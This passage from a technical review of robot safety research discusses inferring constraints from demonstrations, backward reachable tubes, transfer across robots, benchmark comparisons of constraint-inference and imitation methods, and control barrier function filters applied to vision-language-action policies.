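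- A policy that enters the tube will later enter the failure set. A policy that never enters the failure set therefore never enters the tube either.
- The tube includes the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set.

The rules "avoid the failure set" and "avoid the tube" permit the same policies, so the best policies are also the same under both. We therefore can't tell which rule the expert was following, even from unlimited safe demonstrations by one robot.

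A theorem then shows which of the two an ideal version of the method returns. It first trains a policy with no constraint, then finds the function that best separates the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. If ρ(*s*) is how often each of them visits state *s*, that function is

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

If the policy visits a state 2% of the time and the expert 1% of the time, the value is ln 2, or 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the value is infinite, and the method classifies it as forbidden. The expert never enters the tube, so every state in it gets an infinite value.

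The inferred forbidden region equals the tube only if the expert also has some probability of visiting every state outside the tube. This full-support assumption holds in the maximum-entropy model. If the operators always go left, the inferred region includes both the tube and the detour on the right. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full support is hard to guarantee in practice, but note that using many tasks with the same dynamics and constraint relaxes the assumption, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states.

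Full support is also not enough when there are few demonstrations. If an expert passes through a safe state on one trip in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 demonstrations includes it.

The lemma's proof assumes that failure is certain once the robot is in the tube. But with wind or slippery joints, Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst disturbance that could occur. An expert in milder conditions could enter this tube and get out again, so the recovered region might be smaller than the tube.

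### An agile car and a less agile one

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that must get around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The car's state is its position and heading. It rolls forward at 0.6 by default, and the controls can change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the less agile one. Disturbances of up to 0.6 push it along each axis.

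The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest combined push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse only at 0.1, so a strong push can force it into the obstacle from much farther away.

For each version, the researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and recorded about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to these recordings. Separately, they computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million cells. This computation requires knowing the failure set and the dynamics.

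The inferred regions resembled the computed tubes, and both were larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which are hard to fill because each added task requires training another policy. The evidence for the resemblance is mainly visual, because their accuracy chart, according to its caption, uses the failure set rather than the tube for comparison.

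They also suggest why earlier work could overlook the difference. Experiments often use simulated robots that can stop or turn almost immediately, so the tube and the failure set are nearly identical. For an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², the tube extends only 3.1 cm from the vase, which is easy to mistake for an error in the inferred boundary.

### Using the constraint on another robot

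Suppose the demonstrations come from an arm that brakes at 1 m/s², and an engineer applies the inferred constraint to one that brakes at 4 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, the constraint keeps the new arm at least 12.5 cm from the vase, although the arm needs only 3.1 cm to stop. At 3.1 cm from the vase, the constraint limits the arm to 0.25 m/s, although 0.5 m/s would be safe. The new arm therefore moves more slowly than necessary but doesn't hit the vase. Qadri and colleagues add that in some cases a transferred constraint may rule out every policy.

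In the opposite direction, from the agile arm to the less agile one, the risk depends on how the new robot uses the constraint. The constraint permits moving toward the vase at 0.5 m/s until the distance falls below 3.1 cm. If the less agile arm checks only its current state, it starts to brake at that point and hits the vase at 0.43 m/s.

A planner that looks ahead avoids this by simulating the less agile arm's own movements and rejecting any plan that later enters the forbidden region. Every possible plan from 10 cm and 0.5 m/s enters it, so the planner never lets the arm reach that state. The planner needs accurate dynamics for the new arm and must look far enough ahead, here at least the half second the arm takes to stop.

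Qadri and colleagues agree that this transfer isn't overly cautious if the demonstrator's robot was so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They expect excess caution if that robot was only moderately agile, but this seems too pessimistic. In their setup, the moderately agile robot's tube lies inside the less agile robot's tube, where failure is inevitable for the less agile robot. Any state from which the less agile robot can't avoid entering the smaller tube therefore leads to failure, so its planner would have to avoid that state anyway.

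Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations on several robots and forbidding only the states that every resulting constraint forbids. With the two arms here, those states are the tube of the arm with better brakes. A third arm would shrink this set only if it could avoid failure from some state where the arm with better brakes can't, for example by swerving instead of braking.

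Some methods can avoid including the tube in the first place. If the assumed family of shapes includes the failure set, every state that Chou and colleagues label as guaranteed forbidden lies in that set. This supports their claim that the method generalizes across dynamics, although the method needs a model of the demonstrator's robot.

Learning a reward instead doesn't solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of expert models, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may lead to the wrong behavior under another. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a reward learned from a constrained expert is guaranteed to work with new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations under different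 dynamics can help with this too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which a reward that fits experts in two environments also works in a third.

### A new task, a new scene or a new robot

Whether a constraint carries over also depends on its features, the quantities that it takes as input:

| What changes | What must stay the same | Features that can carry over | Features that can fail |
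|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The scene, the robot and the limit | Position on the table, with speed | Progress toward the old goal |
| The scene | The robot and the limit | Distance and speed relative to the vase | Position on the table |
| The robot | The limit | Contact or distance, combined with a model of the new robot | Joint angles, or stopping distances of the old robot |

A map of forbidden positions and speeds is enough for a new task at the same table if the demonstrations cover the area the new task uses. Kim and colleagues' maze is an example of such a map.

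If someone moves the vase 20 cm, the map forbids an empty patch of table and allows the robot to move through the vase. A constraint on the distance between the cup and the vase would still apply, but the robot has to recognize the vase, measure the distance and know what kind of object the limit covers. If the demonstrations contain only one tall white vase, they fit a rule about vases, a rule about tall objects and a rule about white ones. Varied objects can resolve this ambiguity, just as varied tasks can show that the right detour is allowed.

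*ILCL* (2025) tested transfer to new scenes with constraints written as logical rules about the order of events. One such rule might be "don't tilt the cup until it is over the sink." In new simulated environments, the average violation rate was 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, so some cases were considerably worse. A test in which a real robot inserted a peg was only qualitative.

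A constraint learned without speed as a feature should transfer better to another robot arm, but only if that arm's planner looks ahead. If an operator creeps to within 1 cm of the vase, a constraint on position alone has to permit that position at any speed. The inferred region should therefore be close to the failure set, which doesn't depend on the robot's brakes. Zhang and colleagues compared their maze maps at zero speed, where a robot outside an obstacle can stay put. The tube and the failure set coincide there, so we can't tell from their overlap scores which of the two the method would recover at higher speeds.

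Robots also differ in shape, so a constraint on joint angles that keeps a slim arm safe may let a thick one collide. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) keeps the robot's geometry separate from constraints such as keeping a cup upright. After the researchers changed only the robot model in the planner, a different seven-joint arm succeeded in 75% of trials without such constraints and 68% with them. With constraints, most of the drop from the original arm's success rate came from a task with a slim handle, which the new arm's thicker links had trouble getting through.

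This is encouraging for transfer between robots, but the constraints came from a written task description. None of the experiments above inferred a constraint from human demonstrations on one arm and then enforced it on another.

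## Does inferring constraints beat imitation or a learned reward?

When the task stays the same, a learned reward that includes the constraint as a penalty seems to work at least as well as a constraint inferred separately. The separate constraint has an advantage when the task changes, because a new reward can outweigh a penalty but not a hard limit. It is still unclear how either compares with behavior cloning, since the main experiments test other forms of imitation.

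### Four uses of the same recordings

Suppose operators carry the cup past the vase ten times, five times on each side. Behavior cloning trains a policy to repeat their actions and needs only the recordings.

Other imitation methods train a policy to match the states and actions in the operators' demonstrations. The best known, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from an operator or from the policy. The policy gets more reward for steps that resemble an operator's. It trains in a simulator, so its training also covers states that it reaches by mistake. If the cup drifts toward the vase, where no operator took it, the policy gets less reward. Behavior cloning lacks this correction, but both methods produce only a policy for the demonstrated task.

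Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward under which the operators' behavior is the best available. If the engineer already knows part of the reward, here -1 per step, IRL only has to find a correction. The straight route earns -4 and each detour -6, so a correction of -3 at the vase lowers the straight route to -7 and makes the detours best.

Inverse constraint learning returns a cost instead, which in this example is 1 at the vase, and a second algorithm finds the best policy that avoids that cost. Many such algorithms multiply the cost by a number λ, subtract the result from the reward, and raise λ until the violations stop. With λ = 3, the straight route again scores -7.

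### When the multiplier is unnecessary

A correction of -3 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3, so learning both the cost and the multiplier may be needless work. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove when this is true. If *J*<sub>f</sub>(π) is the expected total of a function *f* under policy π, and π<sub>E</sub> is again the expert's policy, ICRL solves a problem with three levels:

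$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

The innermost level finds the expert's strongest competitor. The outer levels adjust the cost and the multiplier until that competitor does no better than the expert. Without the multiplier, two levels remain:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{r-c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-c}(\pi)\big].$$

The theorem states that both problems have the same optimal value if the permitted cost functions form a convex cone. In a cone, multiplying a permitted cost by any non-negative number gives another permitted cost. Non-negative functions form a cone. The original ICRL network outputs scores between 0 and 1, which do not form a cone because tripling a score of 0.5 gives 1.5, outside that range.

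A second, stronger part of the theorem applies when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, with weights of either sign. Any solution to a suitable IRL problem then also solves the constraint problem. A neural network that learns its own features doesn't meet this condition, so this part can guide the practical method but doesn't guarantee its results. Cones also violate an assumption behind Kim and colleagues' guarantees for their multi-task method. Hugessen and colleagues reply that applications with large neural networks often fall outside those guarantees anyway.

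According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a web post about this work, the motivation is that knowing the reward should make the inference easier than in ordinary IRL, though the third level may make it harder.

In practice, Hugessen and colleagues train a policy on the known reward minus the learned cost. They raise the cost on steps the policy takes and lower it on steps the experts take. Their full version, IRL-Plus, also penalizes any cost on the experts' steps, which should be zero because the experts are safe. It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator so that it can adapt to the changing cost.

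### Tests on simulated robots

Until 2022, most research groups tested constraint inference in their own environments, often small grids, using expert data they had generated themselves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests. It includes five simulated robots with position limits, highway scenes that are based on recordings of real traffic and limit speed and distance, and grid worlds in which researchers can inspect the inferred constraint.

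Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers follow, so recordings of them can't be used to check whether an inferred limit is correct. The benchmark therefore adds known limits and trains artificial experts to respect them. The ICRL methods infer constraints by assuming that experts give up reward only when a constraint forces them to, but these experts are not always optimal. In some of the easier environments, the methods outperformed the algorithm that had trained the experts.

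Liu and colleagues compared four methods:

- BC2L trains a classifier to separate expert trips from the policy's trips and uses it as the constraint. Despite the name, it isn't behavior cloning.
- GACL adapts GAIL. It adds the logarithm of a safety score to the reward, so a score near 0 becomes an enormous penalty.
- MECL is the maximum-entropy method with a neural network from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.
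- VICRL, their own method, infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one.

The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one violation, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the robot collects before its first violation. Neither measure is enough alone, because a robot that earns 900 points and then violates a constraint has a higher feasible reward than one that earns 800 without a violation.

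Hugessen and colleagues tested their simpler method on the five robots, with five training runs of 5 million steps each. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of four summary statistics, and its feasible reward was generally higher. It earned about as much feasible reward as GACL but generally violated the limits less often. IRL-Plus, the improved version, had a significantly higher feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics and a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of its improvement over the basic version came from penalizing costs on the experts' steps instead of cutting off the cost at fixed values.

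Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages, and for two of the five robots the confidence intervals of the new method and MECL overlap on both measures. The comparison also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm along with the multiplier, since Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with SAC and MECL used PPO. When they rebuilt the older method with SAC, it performed poorly, and none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. They conclude that simpler IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better.

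The benchmark also includes expert data with violations. Hugessen and colleagues summarize the earlier findings as showing that methods with an explicit multiplier handled such data better than the IRL methods, which could not learn effectively from it. They repeated this test with the HalfCheetah robot, using datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories broke the limit. GACL earned no feasible reward on any of them. MECL and IRL-Plus both kept their violation rates near zero. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

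The result at 80% is surprising, because a policy that copied those experts exactly would break the limit in about 80% of episodes. The explanation may be that a single violating step makes a whole episode count as unsafe. If the experts spend most of each episode inside the limit, the learned cost can still be higher outside it. Checking this would require counting the violating steps in the dataset.

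### The price of a penalty on a new task

All of these tests train and evaluate the robot on the same task. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the rewards or the dynamics change afterwards. In their example, an unsafe route is worth 2 points and a safe one is worth 1. The expert takes the safe route, which any reward correction below -1 on the unsafe route would explain. If the method learns a correction of -1.5, the unsafe route's value falls to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe route is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The old correction lowers the unsafe route only to 1, so the robot would choose it.

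A bonus for fast delivery can likewise outweigh a fixed penalty at the vase, but a hard constraint still rules out the unsafe route.

Yue and colleagues prove a result for each approach, both under hard constraints:

- **Explicit constraint:** Take any action that would violate the constraint and earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. Every cost function that ICRL can validly infer in the first environment keeps the robot from taking that action in the second.
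- **Reward correction:** The transferred correction leads to an unsafe policy if the change in rewards and dynamics raises the value of a forbidden action by more than the margin that the correction had created.

The first result covers only hazards where taking the risk would have helped with the original task. It doesn't protect a second vase in a corner that offered no shortcut until the task changed.

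The advantage is also smaller for soft constraints. New dynamics can change how much each visit to a costly state adds to the total, so Yue and colleagues no longer guarantee safety. They still expect explicit costs to transfer better than corrections, because a change in the reward doesn't offset those costs.

A policy that avoids everything unfamiliar would also be safe, so Yue and colleagues separately prove that a policy trained under the inferred cost will be close to optimal in the new environment if the cost is accurate and the dynamics are similar enough. The proof assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every permitted state has some minimum chance of being visited.

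They tested both approaches in four small grid worlds. In the original environments, the robot moved at random 5% of the time and earned 1 point at the goal. In the new ones, it moved at random 10% of the time and earned 2, 7, 7 or 15 points, depending on the world. Reward correction learned faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. With the explicit constraint, violations fell to zero and the reward reached the expert's level.

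Raising the reward at the goal as much as fifteenfold clearly disadvantages a fixed penalty, because larger rewards can outweigh it. If every reward in the cup example grew sevenfold, the straight route would earn -28 and each detour -42. A correction of -3 would lower the straight route only to -31, which is still better than a detour, so the arm would hit the vase.

Hugessen and colleagues would transfer the learned cost differently, by removing it from the reward and imposing it as a constraint on the new task, with a newly fitted multiplier. If the learned cost at the vase is 3, the multiplier must exceed 14/3, or about 4.7, to make the detours best again. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm makes this adjustment automatically. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since one tests a fixed penalty on the new task and the other recommends refitting the penalty.

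For this to work, the learned function must contain only penalties. A bonus of 3 for each detour explains the recordings just as well as a penalty of 3 at the vase does, but it marks nothing as forbidden. Hugessen and colleagues discourage negative costs, so their method should usually avoid this problem, but the definition Yue and colleagues use allows corrections of either sign. Hugessen and colleagues did not test the transfer they propose. Testing it with both approaches in a grid world would take little effort.

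### Does the explicit constraint need more data?

Yue and colleagues also compare how many samples each approach needs to reach a given accuracy. A sample here is a query to a simulator that can try any action from any state, not a demonstration. The number of samples that guarantees the accuracy grows with 1/(1 - γ)<sup>4</sup> for reward correction and 1/(1 - γ)<sup>6</sup> for explicit constraints, where γ is the discount factor. The second factor is 100 times the first when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times the first when γ = 0.99.

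The explicit method needs more samples because it must estimate which actions would earn more reward than the expert's, and only those actions need an extra cost. Even if all ten operators go left, the detour on the right receives no extra cost because it earns the same reward. This avoids the over-conservative constraints that maximum likelihood tends to produce. But with too few samples, the method could slightly overestimate the right detour's reward and forbid it.

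These ratios make the theoretical gap between the two approaches look more precise than it is. Both numbers are upper limits on the samples a method needs, and either method might need far fewer. The limits also measure accuracy differently, one by the error in the corrections and the other by the error in the costs. Reward correction learned faster in the grid worlds, which agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm a factor of 100.

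### Staying close to the demonstrations

A robot can also use demonstrations to stay safe without recovering any constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, propose SCOPIL, which maximizes the known reward while limiting how far the policy may depart from the expert's:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi)+H(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_E,\pi)\le\delta .$$

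*H*(π) rewards variety in the policy's actions. *D* measures the distance from the expert's policy. In practice, it is the average of -ln π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded steps, adjusted for variety. This term is about 0.1 for a recorded action that the policy gives a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for one it gives 0.01. If half the operators go left and half go right, a policy that never goes right has a very large distance, so SCOPIL has to keep both detours.

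This limit is essentially the behavior cloning loss, used as a constraint on a policy that also seeks reward. It applies only to recorded states, so if the arm drifts to a position no operator visited, the reward alone guides its next move, and the reward favors the shortest way to the goal. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL in a simulated marble maze and report that it can learn to satisfy several constraints at once. They acknowledge that a small departure from the expert can still have serious consequences.

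SafeQIL, which the same researchers presented in 2026, addresses the states outside the recordings. A discriminator estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and the reward for a step becomes roughly

$$R=\varphi\,r+(1-\varphi)\ln\varphi .$$

If the task reward *r* is 1, a step from a state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, and one from a state with φ = 0.1 is worth -1.97. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of an unfamiliar state at that of a similar demonstrated one, so that an untried shortcut doesn't look better than the path the operators took. The robot may still enter unfamiliar states, and it gains by returning to familiar ones. As with other methods that rely on familiarity, a safe detour that nobody demonstrated starts at a disadvantage.

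### Forty trips by a human driver

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with demonstrations from a person who steered by keyboard. This makes their study more relevant to teleoperation than tests with artificial experts, although the robots are small vehicles and not arms. In the tasks, a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, move in a circle without crossing boundaries, press the right buttons or push an object. Each method learned from the same 40 trips, none of which violated a constraint. The table shows the average reward and the average safety cost per episode over three training runs:

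| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| Reward only (SAC) | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| GAIL with SAC | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| ICRL, own best settings | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | -0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | -15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
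| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | -14.1 / 34.7 | -9.1 / 55.8 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | -3.8 / 70.1 | -0.6 / 57.2 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers safety costs compared with methods that infer constraints. SafeQIL did have consistently lower costs than ICRL, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. On two of these, Button and Push, VICRL also earned much lower rewards than SafeQIL. On Circle, it earned about as much reward as SafeQIL with less than a fifth of the safety cost.

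GAIL, the only pure imitation method in the test, had a higher average cost than SafeQIL on all four tasks and a higher reward on three. But GAIL had lower costs on all four than ICRL did with its own best settings. So explicit constraint inference didn't reliably beat imitation here, even on tasks the methods had demonstrations for.

On the Goal task, VICRL and the first version of ICRL made little difference compared with PPO, the algorithm they use to train their policies, which had a cost of 57 to 61 without any constraint. This suggests that they failed to find an effective constraint. ICRL and VICRL were also less safe than SAC, which ignores the constraint, but that gap may come from using PPO rather than from the constraints they inferred.

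On Button and Push, the human driver earned a higher reward than every method that learned from the demonstrations, and did so without any violations. The tasks therefore don't force a choice between safety and success. The averages are also uncertain. SafeQIL's average cost of 70.1 on Button has a standard deviation of 73.0 across the three runs.

It isn't clear which parts of SafeQIL are responsible for its results. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost on the Goal task fell from 34.2 to 29.0 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3. Without the limit, results also varied more between runs, so it may make training more consistent. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost to 45.0.

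When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated the Goal and Push tests with two, four and eight times as many trips, the trade-off between reward and cost got worse for most methods, although GAIL partly recovered with the largest dataset. They suspect that the driver's strategy changed between sessions, so that the recordings contained different actions for very similar states.

This is unexpected for constraint inference, because driving past an obstacle on both sides should help a method recognize that both sides are safe. The learning algorithms may have trouble fitting such mixed data even though it contains more information about the constraint, or settings chosen for 40 trips may not suit 320. Training on 320 trips that all use a single strategy would help separate these explanations.

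### What each method needs and returns

In this table, only the ranges for GAIL, VICRL and SafeQIL can be compared with each other, because they cover the same four tasks. The other results come from different tests.

| Method | Needed besides demonstrations | Output | Measured reward | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nothing | Policy | Not in these comparisons | Not in these comparisons |
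| GAIL with SAC | Simulator | Policy | 0.1 to 11.9 | Cost of 34.0 to 98.2 |
| SCOPIL | Simulator and reward | Policy | Effective policies reported in a marble maze | Compliance with several constraints reported |
| SafeQIL | Simulator and reward | Policy | -3.8 to 27.1 | Cost of 29.3 to 70.1 |
| IRL-Plus | Simulator and reward | Policy and a cost that acts as a penalty | More than MECL on average, on five robots | Mostly fewer than MECL |
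| Reward correction on a new task | Simulator and both rewards | Correction to the reward | Varied across four grids | Above zero |
| Explicit constraint on a new task | Simulator and both rewards | Cost function | Close to the expert's in four grids | Fell to zero |
| VICRL | Simulator and reward | Policy and a distribution over constraints | -14.1 to 26.3 | Cost of 5.5 to 63.0 |

Every method in the table except behavior cloning has to try actions in a simulator. Counterfactual KKT avoids this by learning the robot's dynamics from the demonstrations.

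### The missing comparison with VLA models

None of these studies compares a VLA model with an inferred constraint on the same manipulation task. The VLA benchmarks use arms, camera images and everyday objects, while the tests of constraint inference mostly use vehicles, walking robots and grids, with states described by a short list of numbers. So π0.5's 10% collision rate in the hardest tasks with a hand can't be compared with any cost in the tables above.

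The tabletop tasks of Cui and colleagues, which already come with demonstrations, would be a good place for a direct test. Researchers could train five policies on the same demonstrations:

1. π0.5, fine-tuned by behavior cloning on camera images.
2. A smaller policy, also trained by behavior cloning, that receives the exact positions of the objects.
3. A GAIL policy that receives the same positions.
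4. A policy trained with a reward correction, using the same positions.
5. A policy trained under an explicitly inferred constraint, using the same positions.

The second policy is necessary because a constraint method that knows exactly where the vase stands might beat π0.5 only because it has better information. Comparing the second policy with the last one would isolate the benefit of inferring the constraint. Comparing the second policy with π0.5 would show the combined effect of camera images, model size and earlier training.

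The test should include familiar scenes, obstacles in new positions and a second obstacle on the route that most demonstrations took. Another condition could add a bonus for fast delivery. The methods that use a reward could use the bonus directly, whereas π0.5 could receive only an instruction to hurry. Researchers should count successes, collisions and runs that end in neither. They would need about 200 runs per policy in each condition to reliably distinguish a 10% collision rate from a 20% one.

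The theory predicts little difference in familiar scenes. An explicit constraint should help most when an obstacle blocks the demonstrated route or when the bonus makes a shortcut more attractive, as long as the constraint depends on distance to the obstacle rather than a fixed position on the table. If the second policy avoided collisions just as well in those conditions, inferring the constraint would add little safety on such tasks. A second round with teleoperated demonstrations would still be necessary because the existing ones come from a motion planner.

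## How can a constraint be enforced on a cloned policy?

An engineer can correct a cloned policy's actions while the robot runs, or train the policy further so that it proposes safer ones. In the published tests, both approaches reduce violations, but neither reliably eliminates them.

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if necessary. The policy doesn't need retraining, so the filter can protect a vase that someone put on the table a minute ago. Training the policy further can also enforce a constraint. This adds no computation when the robot runs, but the policy may not react to a hazard that the training didn't cover.

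Either way, the constraint has to come from somewhere. In October 2025, Yang and Sibai presented a filter called ICL-CBF, which takes it from demonstrations, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, instead train a VLA model against costs defined for their simulator. The main methods compare as follows:

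| Method | Source of the constraint | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| ICL-CBF | Expert demonstrations | Filter |
| AEGIS, by Hu and colleagues | A vision-language model and depth data | Filter |
| Chunk filter, by Cui and colleagues | A written rule about distance | Filter |
| SafeVLA | Written rules, expressed as costs | Further training |
| ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi | Safety scores from a vision-language model | Further training |
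| Preference training, by Fan and colleagues | Safety labels on recorded runs | Further training |

Only ICL-CBF infers an implicit constraint. The other methods enforce limits that a researcher set or a model generated, whether or not the operators followed them.

### Slowing down near the vase

Most of these filters use a control barrier function *h*, which gives every state *x* a number. The number is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. For *h* to qualify, the robot must always have some action *u* that satisfies

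$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a positive rate chosen by the engineer. The general definition replaces α*h* with any increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the boundary, but *h* cannot fall at all at the boundary, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

The filter then finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

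$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\,\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach with cars in mind. The problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. In AEGIS, solving it takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

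Let *h* be the distance from the cup to the vase, and α be 2 per second. At 10 cm, the cup may approach at no more than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s. The filter would reduce a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s, but leave 0.1 m/s unchanged. The limit is 0.1 m/s at 5 cm and 0.02 m/s at 1 cm, so a cup that always moves at the limit keeps getting closer to the vase but never touches it.

This guarantee requires the filter to update the speed continuously. If the filter checks the speed only at the start of each 8-action chunk, and the robot executes 15 actions a second, a cup moving at 0.2 m/s travels 10.7 cm before the next check and hits the vase. AEGIS avoids this by checking every action, 20 times a second. Cui and colleagues apply the condition to the whole chunk. In their test on a real robot, a fragile bottle blocked π0's direct path, and the filtered actions moved the arm around it.

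The arm must also be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. With α at 10 per second, the value AEGIS uses, the filter allows the cup to approach at 1 m/s from 10 cm away. An arm that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop from that speed. For such an arm, distance alone is not a valid barrier function, and *h* must also depend on speed.

The same condition could limit force. If the limit is 30 N and the arm presses with 20 N, then *h* is 10 N, and with α = 2 the force may rise by at most 20 N per second. On a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the arm can therefore press deeper at no more than 2 mm/s. Such a filter would need a force reading and a good estimate of the stiffness.

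### A barrier function from demonstrations

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues learned barrier functions from safe trajectories and known dynamics, adding artificial examples of violations around the edge of the demonstrated region. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues extended the approach to imperfect measurements and tested it with camera images in a driving simulator.

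Yang and Sibai replace these invented violations with inferred ones. They start from a reference controller, which heads for the goal and ignores safety. It plays the part that the known reward plays in other methods, because the expert should depart from it only where a constraint requires. Training works in rounds:

1. Run the reference controller in simulation and label the states it visits as safe or unsafe, using the current estimate of the constraint.
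2. Train a neural network on these labels to serve as the barrier function.
3. Run the reference controller again with this network as a filter.
4. Raise the estimated constraint where the filtered controller goes and lower it where the experts go, then repeat.

Ideally, the inferred constraint is the backward reachable tube. The tube complicates transfer to another robot, but a filter for the same robot needs the tube's boundary. From every state outside the tube, the robot has some action that keeps it outside, even if its brakes are weak.

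Yang and Sibai tested the method on four small simulated systems. They compared it with a barrier function trained on the true safety labels:

| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Success, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
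| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Lindemann and colleagues' method did much worse on most of these systems. It never collided with the circle but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs, and with the car it collided in 69.3% of runs.

The quadrotor's collision rate was high partly because Yang and Sibai, to save time, trained the barrier function only in the last round and searched a grid of possible actions in earlier rounds. Training it in every round took about 25% longer and lowered the collision rate to 9.3%. The results also depend on the cutoff between safe and unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set separately for each system.

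These conditions favor the method because the experts were themselves controllers that used barrier functions. A person who habitually passes on the left also departs from the reference controller, and the method would learn this habit as part of the constraint.

A cloned policy can't serve as the method's reference controller during training, because it already copies the operators' detours, leaving little difference from the demonstrations for the constraint to explain. An engineer could infer the constraint with a controller that drives straight to the goal, then use the resulting filter on the cloned policy. Yang and Sibai didn't test this combination, and none of their systems was a robot arm.

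### A vision-language model picks the obstacle

AEGIS needs no demonstrations. It gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image, and the model identifies the object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth data give the positions of its points in space. AEGIS removes stray points, fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest, and represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids.

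Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, their set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles:

| Actions available | Policy | Collision-free episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Translation and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

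Task success rose along with safety because the arm knocked over fewer obstacles. The longest tasks were an exception. With rotation allowed, their success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%. A likely reason is that the filter sometimes pushes the arm into positions that are rare in the demonstrations, such as unusually high above the table. Hu and colleagues observed that the policy may then behave erratically and fail to return to the task.

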